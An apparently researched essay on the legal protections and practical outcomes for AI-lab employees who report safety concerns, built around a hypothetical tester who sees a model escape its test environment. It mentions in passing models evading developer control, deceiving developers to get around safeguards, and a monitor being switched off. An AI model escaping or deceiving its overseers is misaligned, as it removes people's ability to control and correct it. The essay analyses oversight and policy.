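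Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, and some feared that these executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Employees' objections may have contributed to these decisions, but neither company said so.

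The report doesn't show how common the complaint about executives is, since unhappy employees are more likely to talk to a journalist. It does suggest that staff can argue about risk quite freely inside both companies. Their difficulty seems closer to that of the Challenger engineers, who were heard but couldn't stop the launch, than to that of Saunders's caller, whose report gets buried.

### Outside evaluators inside the labs

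Labs have recently begun bringing in outsiders who might hear such concerns. In October 2026 Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six with company equipment and desks. METR will publish its assessments, though Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work.

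Dario Amodei had earlier written that such evaluators should check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and "report incidents" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). An employee who told METR about a hidden escape would be helping it do that. Gyges argues that METR is still no real check, because it has few staff, close social ties to lab employees and only powers that Anthropic can withdraw. That is a fair objection to comparing METR with a bank regulator, but it matters less to an employee who mainly wants a technically competent outsider to know what happened.

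OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, each working on a limited assessment (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). One of them, Apollo Research, is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine human control. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

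Suppose Ruth worked at OpenAI and told Apollo that someone had switched off a monitor during a test. Apollo couldn't publish her statement on its own, but it would know which logs to ask for. If OpenAI declined to confirm her account, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. Her tip would have some value even if OpenAI disputed it, provided Apollo's agreed access covered the logs. That access may be narrow. By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had cut back the pilot, possibly so far that Apollo could not reach a conclusion (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)).

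Both companies announced these arrangements as assessments of models and safeguards, not as a way for staff to raise complaints. Evaluators may talk to employees as part of that work, but that doesn't guarantee that any worried employee may approach them in confidence and without permission.

People can lose their jobs over the difference. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers said working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). Whoever is right, an employee who wants to take an incident to an evaluator should first get a written answer on whether she is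 allowed to and what the evaluator may do with her name.

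## How far does the law protect an insider who speaks?

Ruth would need permission to talk to an outside evaluator because she has almost certainly signed a contract that limits what she can tell outsiders. If she breaks it, the lab can dismiss her, sue her for damages or ask a court to order her to stop. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers, so it would not protect her from the lab. Her protection comes from separate statutes, most of which cover only certain employees, subjects and listeners.

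### What a contract can forbid

Ruth's confidentiality agreement would prohibit her from disclosing the escape, but it would generally leave her free to discuss what is already public. A non-disparagement agreement could prohibit her from sharing even her 15% estimate, if a judge thought the estimate reflected badly on the lab.

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign very broad promises of both kinds or lose shares they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the terms would have indefinitely barred former employees from criticising the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign.

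Within days of the press coverage, OpenAI promised not to enforce the terms and released most former employees from their agreements not to criticise it. Sam Altman apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

The episode ended because of publicity rather than a court ruling, so the law that had allowed OpenAI to propose such terms did not change. Bullock and Arnold think a court might refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower. But someone who would probably win a lawsuit may still keep quiet to avoid one, particularly if her employer can afford far better lawyers.

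California already forbids severance terms that stop a former employee from discussing conduct at work that she has reason to believe is unlawful. That would help Ruth if her lab had broken the law, but not if she thought its lawful plans were reckless.

### California's SB 53

The most relevant statute for Ruth is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may not punish a "covered employee" for making certain reports, or use a contract or policy to prevent those reports.

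A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Ruth tests models, so she probably qualifies. It is less clear whether an engineer who trains them does. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, suggests that most staff whose work relates to safety are likely to be covered. On a narrower reading, the law would protect only people who deal with catastrophic risks. The law doesn't protect contractors, although labs often hire them to test models. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing who is covered.

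The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information shows a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. (A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage.) The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

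- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The escape fits the last description, but Ruth would also need grounds for thinking that it pointed to harm on that scale. Her case would be strong if the model had got out and started probing a power company's network, but much weaker if it had only opened a web page it was not supposed to see. LawAI worries that employees will stay silent because they can't tell whether a new and uncertain danger is large enough. It also notes that the wording seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths.

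Under SB 53, Ruth could report to the state attorney general, a "federal authority", a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem. LawAI warns that a "federal authority" may not include a member of Congress. The list omits journalists and private evaluators such as METR, so the law gives Ruth no clear right to tell an evaluator about the escape, even one who works in her office.

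California's older whistleblower law also protects any employee, covered or not, who reasonably believes the law has been broken and reports it to a government agency or to someone at work with authority over her or the problem. SB 53 made this law more useful by giving labs new duties, which means employees have more kinds of violation to report. A lab may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

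If Ruth's lab published a safety report that called its test environments secure and left out the escape, a colleague in sales could therefore report the lab too. But the lab may have had no duty to report the escape itself. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get round its controls also counts, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

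Proving retaliation can be harder than proving that a report was accurate. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

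Under SB 53, once a covered employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask a judge to intervene before the trial, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would frighten other covered employees into silence. If she wins, the court can make the lab pay her legal fees.

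The state's own penalty would worry a lab much less than the damages it might owe the employee and the documents it might have to produce in court. LawAI puts the penalty at a maximum of $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of $500 million, the revenue above which SB 53 treats a company as a large developer.

SB 53 also addresses a gap in OpenAI's internal policy, which sets no deadline for reviewing a safety concern. A large developer must give covered employees an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It must send the person who made the report monthly updates, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter. A covered employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but she needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation case, so someone sincere but careless could use the channel correctly and still lose her job.

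It is unclear how much California's attorney general can do with a report if the lab has broken no law. Attorney General Rob Bonta did sue OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). But that suit followed cybersecurity incidents, so it is weak evidence of how the office would treat a warning about something that hasn't happened yet.

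### New York, the European Union and Britain

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But New York's general whistleblower law was already broader than California's in the ways that matter most to an AI worker. It protects current and former employees and many individual contractors, in every industry, who report a violation of the law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger doesn't have to threaten 50 people.

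A New Yorker can take her report to a supervisor or a public body, including Congress. She must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer first, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger. If the company retaliates, she has two years to sue. A court can order the company to reinstate her and pay her lost wages and legal fees, and can add punitive damages if the company acted maliciously. Ruth would be better off in New York if she doubted that the escape could lead to a disaster large enough for SB 53 to apply.

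In the European Union, the AI Act extended the 2019 whistleblower directive to cover breaches of the act from 2 August 2026. The directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders, board members and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Protecting relatives would matter in San Francisco, where, as LawAI points out, both partners in a couple often work in AI.

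A European whistleblower can report inside the company or go straight to an authority, provided she has reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. National laws must give her remedies, and the employer has to show that any punishment had nothing to do with her report. Unlike the American statutes, the EU directive also protects some disclosures to the public. She can go public if she has told an authority and it has taken no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases). She can also do so straight away if she reasonably believes that a breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage.

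That exception seems to suit someone worried about AI, but it still requires a breach. The AI Act mainly regulates models on the European market, so it might not cover the escape of an unreleased model. Ruth also works in California, and European law would probably not protect her just because her lab has customers in Paris.

Google DeepMind's London staff are covered by Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998, which protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if nobody has broken the law. The act voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. Workers can sometimes go to the press under the act, but they must meet stricter conditions and normally can't do it for money.

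### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

Federal law protects people who report wrongs against investors much better than it protects people who report dangers to the public. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting fraud at Enron. The Act protects employees of publicly traded companies, and employees of their contractors, when they report suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a manager.

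An employee who suffers retaliation must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days. If she wins, she can get her job back and recover her lost pay with interest and her costs. In Murray v. UBS (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that she doesn't have to prove that her employer meant to retaliate, only that her report contributed to its decision.

Sarbanes-Oxley is the main protection that Anthropic's staff gained when the company listed its shares in November 2026. An employee now has a federal claim if the company punishes her for telling her manager that a statement to investors was false, whereas before the listing she had to rely mostly on California law. As a listed company, Anthropic must also give staff a confidential, anonymous way to send concerns about accounting or auditing to the board's audit committee.

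Sarbanes-Oxley could protect a safety researcher too, if she can connect the danger to something the company tells investors. If Ruth reasonably believes that a sentence in her lab's next quarterly report misleads shareholders about escapes, she can tell the lab's lawyers or the SEC. Her complaint would have to be about the misleading sentence, because the act doesn't cover a danger to the public that makes no difference to investors.

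The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money but protects fewer people. An employee can sue directly in federal court, usually within six years, and gets twice her lost pay if she wins. In Digital Realty v. Somers (2018), a company had fired an executive after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers but not to the SEC. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he was therefore not a "whistleblower" under Dodd-Frank.

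An employee who wants Dodd-Frank's protection should write to the SEC before the company retaliates, even if she also plans to raise the matter at work. This is in tension with the good moral reasons for telling the company first, but she could do both on the same day.

Dodd-Frank covers private companies as well as public ones, so OpenAI's staff can use it. It offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what the government collects in a successful case worth more than $1 million. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012. A reward can support someone through several years of unemployment, though a person who only wants to stop a dangerous experiment may find it distasteful.

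The SEC's Rule 21F-17 also bars anyone from impeding a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In July 2024 OpenAI insiders complained to the SEC that the company's agreements violated it, and Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, wrote to Altman about the same agreements. Ruth's lab can't lawfully use anything she has signed to keep her from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. The rule doesn't cover conversations with a reporter or with an agency that regulates something else.

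### Giving trade secrets to an official

Ruth might also worry that the escape record contains trade secrets, such as details of how the model works. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives her immunity from federal and state trade-secret claims if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The immunity also covers disclosing a secret in a sealed court filing.

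The immunity is valuable because trade-secret theft can lead to criminal charges as well as a lawsuit. But it requires a suspected violation, so Ruth may not qualify if she tells an official that the escape was dangerous without suspecting that the lab broke the law. SB 53 might still stop the lab from punishing her. The immunity wouldn't excuse her for breaking into a colleague's account to get the record.

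She can lower the risk by describing what she saw and letting the official ask the lab for the logs, instead of copying them herself. Courts have sometimes forgiven employees who took a few documents that clearly supported their claims, but they have been much less lenient with people who downloaded everything they could reach.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Grassley introduced with two other Republicans and three Democrats, would replace some of this patchwork with a single federal rule. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act.

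The bill protects reports about an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first term is narrower than its name suggests, covering only security lapses that could let a person acquire state-of-the-art AI technology "by theft or other means". A weak password on the server that stores a model would count, but a model's escape from a test probably wouldn't unless the model copied itself somewhere an outsider could take it.

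Ruth would therefore have to rely on the definition of an AI violation, which includes any breach of federal law connected with AI and any failure to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This wording is broader than SB 53's because it sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have worked under a similar standard for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

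However, the wording concerns the company's response as well as the danger. If Ruth's lab shut the model down within minutes, fixed the weakness and told its board, she might have no failure to report, even if the danger was real. Her evidence should cover what managers did after the escape and when they did it.

The bill protects a whistleblower who turns out to be wrong only if she "reasonably believes" that the conduct was a vulnerability or a violation. This is stricter than the good-faith test supporters often describe, because a sincere belief must also be reasonable.

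Under the bill, someone who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court, with a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal fees. If Ruth earned $400,000 a year and spent a year out of work, she would receive $800,000 in back pay. If she had also lost $3 million in unvested shares, she would have to claim them as compensatory damages because the bill doesn't mention shares, and the outcome would be harder to predict.

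The bill would also prevent insiders from signing these rights away, including by agreeing to take disputes to private arbitration. This provision addresses the OpenAI episode most directly. A lab could still write a broad non-disparagement clause but could not use it against a report that the bill protects. The clause might still deter a critic who wanted to address the public.

Bullock and Arnold support the bill partly because it places little burden on companies, which only have to refrain from retaliating. They accept that labs have a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets, and that a broader law might let a disgruntled employee hand those secrets to a competitor. They also acknowledge that the bill would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, and probably would not protect reports of "highly speculative future harms".

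Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and it was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Twenty-two whistleblower, technology and consumer groups had backed it (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither version appears to have become law by early December.

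The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Its prospects look reasonably good, because its original sponsors came equally from both parties and Democrats are about to take control of both houses. Other AI bills in the new Congress could also carry the protections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would create a federal regulator for advanced models.

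None of those three bills would override stronger state laws. This helps anyone relying on SB 53, which does not apply where federal law overrides it. Six months earlier, a bipartisan House draft had proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### Lawful conduct and a public audience

Most of these laws protect someone who tells an authority about illegal conduct or a specific danger. But insiders who fear a catastrophe often want to tell the public that a whole industry is doing something lawful but reckless.

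Bullock and Arnold describe an imaginary lab whose safety testers find that a new model can, with some manipulation, carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the lab adds safeguards that its staff think users could easily get round, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model. When Bullock and Arnold wrote this in mid-2025, it was doubtful whether such a lab would have broken any law, and so whether an employee could safely report it.

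SB 53 has since closed part of that gap in California, because misrepresenting the results would now probably be illegal. But suppose the lab published the results honestly and released the model anyway. An employee could report it only if she could show a specific and substantial danger of the kind SB 53 covers. If she objected that building ever more powerful models is too dangerous for anyone, she would have no violation and probably no specific danger to report.

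Legal protection can also depend on whom the insider tells. American law protects some people who warn the press, but they work for the government. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, learned that his agency was cancelling missions on overnight flights to save money, soon after it had warned of a hijacking plot. His supervisor did nothing, so he told a reporter. Members of Congress protested and the agency reversed the decision. It later fired him for revealing sensitive information.

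The Supreme Court ruled for MacLean in 2015 because the federal whistleblower law protects disclosures of a substantial and specific danger unless a statute or presidential order forbids them, and the agency had relied only on its own regulations. The whistleblower law would not have protected him if he had worked for an AI lab and told the same reporter about an equally serious danger.

Lawmakers have some good reasons to favour reports to authorities over public disclosure. A regulator can keep the details of an escape from attackers and competitors, and can check a mistaken report before it frightens anyone. These reasons depend on a regulator that understands the report and can act on it. Without such a regulator, the law directs an insider to someone who may be unable to use her warning. The European directive handles this better by letting her go public if the authority fails to respond.

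None of these reasons applies to an opinion that contains no secrets, but whistleblower statutes hardly protect opinions. Most American employees work "at will", which means a company can dismiss them for almost any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid. A lab could probably dismiss Ruth for embarrassing it on television. California bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, and the state's courts have read this to include supporting a cause. If Ruth gave her 15% estimate while arguing for a law to slow AI development, she might have a claim, though the lab would probably reply that it had dismissed her for harming its business.

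### Four things Ruth might say

The table applies if Ruth works in California for a listed lab that SB 53 covers and the escape involved no classified government work.

| What Ruth does | What could the lab do? | What would protect her? |
|---|---|---|
| States her 15% estimate publicly and reveals no secret | Probably dismiss her; sue her only if she has signed an enforceable non-disparagement agreement | Almost no whistleblower law; *perhaps* California's rule on political activity |
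| Reports the escape in confidence to the state attorney general | It could not lawfully punish her if SB 53 applies | SB 53, *if* she is a covered employee and the danger is large enough; trade-secret immunity, *if* she suspects a violation |
| Gives the test record to a journalist | Dismiss her and sue for breach of confidence, and perhaps for taking trade secrets | Very little |
| Publishes the test record herself | The same, with potentially higher damages | Very little |

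Reporting the escape to the attorney general is much safer than the other options, but not completely safe. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so judges have had little time to decide who counts as a covered employee or how likely a catastrophe has to be. Governor Gavin Newsom signed more AI laws and worker protections on 30 September 2026 (Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026)), so she should check the current text before relying on the 2025 version.

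Ruth takes almost the same legal risk whether she gives the record to a journalist or publishes it herself, though the results may differ. A journalist can leave out the escape method and refuse to name her, and California strongly protects reporters from having to identify a source. But the lab may work out who had access to the record. If Ruth posts the whole file, she can't limit the damage afterwards, and a court may hold her responsible for destroying the value of a trade secret.

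Some of these answers would change if she worked elsewhere or on a classified project. In New York, she could report the escape to a public body without showing that it might kill dozens of people. In the lab's Dublin office, she might have a right to publish if the escape involved a breach of the AI Act and the authorities had ignored her report. If the test were part of a classified project, telling a journalist about it could be a crime anywhere in the United States.

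Before doing any of these things, Ruth should see an employment lawyer who has represented whistleblowers and does not work for the lab. What she says to the lawyer in order to get legal advice is normally privileged, and if she suspects a violation of the law, the trade-secret immunity lets her describe the trade secrets too. The lawyer can then work out which agency has authority over the escape and write the report to meet the conditions of as many statutes as possible.

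## What has going public achieved, and what has it cost?

Whistleblower law would give Ruth little protection if she announced her 15% estimate on television. Several lab employees have published such estimates anyway. Most seem to have suffered little harm, though it is harder to tell how much good they did by publishing.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven messages on X. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". Nolan reports him saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". He urged other researchers to call for "different conditions" instead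 of putting their heads down. In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the blogger paddo quotes a later message saying that the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

The thread contained opinions and arguments but almost no confidential facts. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would start cutting corners if the race continued. Axios' headline called him a whistleblower, but he was objecting to a strategy that both companies pursue openly.

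Evan Hubinger replied that "Jacob is correct here" and gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and was "not clearly on track" to have one (Axios). City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he was worried about future systems and stressed that current models posed little risk. Samuel Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

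By the next morning the thread had passed 100 million views, and paddo counted 169 million for the first message by 13 September. No earlier resignation from a lab had drawn nearly as many views. A view is one appearance on a screen, so the number of readers was lower.

An Anthropic spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company also said it wanted a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace the release of powerful models. OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. Five days after the resignation, Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than" he disagreed with him.

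Amodei agreed only in part. In an essay published the day before, he had written that pacing AI "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon thought a temporary halt might be necessary. paddo concludes that the two men agreed about the danger but disagreed about who should be in charge of it. That seems fair, since Coxon had also objected to private companies deciding when to begin the final stretch towards superintelligence.

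Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares but kept his equity in OpenAI. According to Goertzel's *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Coxon told TIME that he hoped to help the public understand what the next few years will look like. Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's city council, invited him to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of AI companies (The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026)). Anthropic does not appear to have punished Hubinger, Marks or Benton.

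### Earlier departures and the July letter

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He was 75 and already famous, so he risked less than a younger researcher would have. News organisations around the world reported what he said.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI later let him keep the equity he had risked by refusing to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might escape human control.

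Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within two weeks, he had a similar job at Anthropic, and OpenAI had announced a new board safety committee. His resignation may have contributed to that decision, but OpenAI was under heavy criticism for several reasons that month.

The clearest success from this period is that OpenAI dropped the contract terms that Kokotajlo had refused. Journalists could print those terms, readers could see what was wrong with them, and the company could fix the problem in days. Journalists can't show readers a 10% chance of extinction in the same way, and a company can't fix it in days.

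The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* was a different kind of warning because nobody had to resign. Its signatories included several Anthropic co-founders, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). By September more than 1,300 people had signed. The worry is hard to dismiss as one person's obsession when so many people share it, but readers can't tell from the signatures how worried each person is. Some may put the risk at 1% and others at 50%.

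A resignation is better evidence of sincerity because the speaker gives up a job. It also lets critics easily reply that the speaker no longer knows what is happening inside the company. Coxon's critics also said that he had worked at Anthropic only briefly. He said he had been there for four months, and Goertzel notes that other reports say six weeks.

Hubinger's statement was credible because he still led Anthropic's alignment research, so he was in a good position to know whether the company had a plan for superintelligence, and admitting that it had none did not flatter him or his employer. But readers may wonder what a current employee is leaving out. Coxon and Hubinger were more persuasive together than either would have been alone, because Coxon had given something up and Hubinger could confirm what Coxon said.

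paddo thinks those confirmations explain why the thread spread so far. Lichtenberg offers another explanation, which is that Americans had turned against the AI industry over data centres. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February with his letter about a world "in peril", opinion was only starting to turn, and his post drew about a million views. Nobody can rerun September without Hubinger's reply or without the data centres, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

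### How one speaker can prompt others

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how a single person can set off a crowd. His main example was a riot, but the model can also apply to an AI lab. Suppose 100 employees are worried, and each will speak publicly only after a certain number of others have, a number Granovetter called the person's threshold.

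Suppose 100 employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a threshold is the number of others who must speak before that employee will. The employee with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which prompts the employee with a threshold of 1. Those two are enough for the employee with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

If the second employee's threshold were 2 instead of 1 and everyone else's stayed the same, the first employee would still speak, but nobody would follow, because all the others would be waiting for at least two people to speak first. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, so the two labs would look almost identical in a survey. An outsider who sees one resignation followed by silence therefore can't conclude that the other 99 employees are calm.

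A letter can solve the problem of nobody being willing to speak second. The organisers could ask each employee privately how many other signatures she would need, and publish only once every signer's number had been met. Even in the second lab, all 100 employees would sign, because none of them needs more than 99 others.

Granovetter's model takes thresholds as given. The economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), explained why they can be high even when many people agree. People hide beliefs that might lose them a job or a friend, which Kuran called preference falsification. Their silence encourages others to stay silent too, as Leahy and Alfour complained of AI researchers. If a few people speak up, the process can quickly reverse. Kuran used this theory to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many participants.

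Coxon's claim that senior people sound calm in the press and afraid in private describes preference falsification. Zvi Mowshowitz called the response to the thread a "preference cascade", and paddo agrees. At least the first step of a cascade happened, since Hubinger mentioned Coxon by name in his reply.

There is little evidence for more than that. Hubinger may have been willing to speak all along and lacked only an occasion. Much of the fear was also already public, since Amodei had given his 25% estimate in 2025 and more than a thousand employees had signed the July letter. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" in September, but he had already published a post favouring a slower pace two days before Coxon resigned. Apart from him, paddo lists three Anthropic researchers and two OpenAI safety staff who spoke up, which is a small cascade for companies with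 thousands of employees.

Kuran's theory is also a reason for caution about statements made since then. Once alarm becomes respectable, people who are only mildly worried may exaggerate their concern, and colleagues who think Coxon was wrong may not say so. Lichtenberg, drawing on Kuran's work with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, makes the related point that a claim can seem more plausible just because people keep repeating it. The 169 million views therefore don't make Coxon more likely to be right than Sharma was.

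### What happens to whistleblowers elsewhere

Researchers know much more about employees who expose fraud than about those who warn of disasters. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed each one. Employees accounted for 17%, ahead of auditors (10%) and the SEC (7%).

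Among those employees whose names became public, 82% said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Money seems to have influenced who came forward. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

The study could include only frauds that somebody had exposed. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), the same three economists estimated that about two-thirds of frauds go undetected. They looked at former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had to hire new auditors after the firm collapsed in 2002. The new auditors had a strong reason to search the old accounts for problems. If most frauds stay hidden even though many employees must know about them, silence inside a company is weak evidence that nothing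 is wrong.

Other studies suggest that whistleblowers do achieve something. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Andrew Call and colleagues, 2018) compared US cases that involved a whistleblower with cases that didn't. In cases with a whistleblower, regulators began proceedings sooner, penalties were higher, and guilty executives got longer prison sentences. This may be partly because employees are more likely to report the worst frauds.

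Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) tested whether the prospect of a whistleblower deters fraud. They compared companies that the Dodd-Frank Act had newly exposed to whistleblower rewards with companies that similar state laws already covered. The chance of accounting fraud fell 12% to 22% more in the newly exposed group. If this holds for AI labs, a protected right to report could make them safer even if few employees used it.

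Whistleblowing can harm people well beyond the loss of a job. Peter van der Velden and colleagues (2019) assessed 27 Dutch whistleblowers and found that about 85% had severe anxiety, depression, sleeping problems or similar symptoms, and almost half had symptoms at a clinical level. The sample is tiny, and people who are suffering may be more willing to join the study, but the figures should still worry anyone who plans to blow the whistle without support.

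For Ruth, these studies, like the hotline records, are more relevant to reporting the escape than to publishing her 15% estimate, because they mostly concern alleged lawbreaking that an authority could investigate. The 82% figure is therefore probably too high for people who only give an opinion. Hubinger, Marks and Benton kept their jobs, while the three researchers OpenAI fired in October were accused of breaking its rules on sensitive information. These six cases are consistent with labs tolerating pessimism much better than disclosure, but they are too few to prove it.

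A contractor who tests models for an hourly wage probably couldn't count on finding a new job as quickly as Leike did.

### What followed in September, and why

Coxon's thread quickly got politicians' attention. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action, according to Solender (2026), *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI. In Britain the Labour politician Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence.

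The attention did not quickly lead to legislation. The House had only four working days left before the November election, and its Republican leaders gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring such extreme predictions to Congress usually damage their own credibility. Several of the proposals were also older than the thread. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, had already been drafting his bill to pause AI development.

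The table lists other events that people might credit to Coxon.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Did the thread cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee | Almost certainly not, because choosing a director takes longer than a day |
| 12 September | Amodei published his essay on pacing AI | It may have affected the timing, but the essay also responds to the summer's incidents |
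| 13 September | Amodei told CNN that he mostly agreed with Coxon | Yes |
| 5 October | New York's city council scheduled a hearing on AI bills | It explains Coxon's invitation, but not necessarily the bills |
| October and November | Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access | Unclear; Amodei's essay had proposed something similar |
| November | California sued OpenAI | Probably not, since the suit followed cybersecurity incidents |

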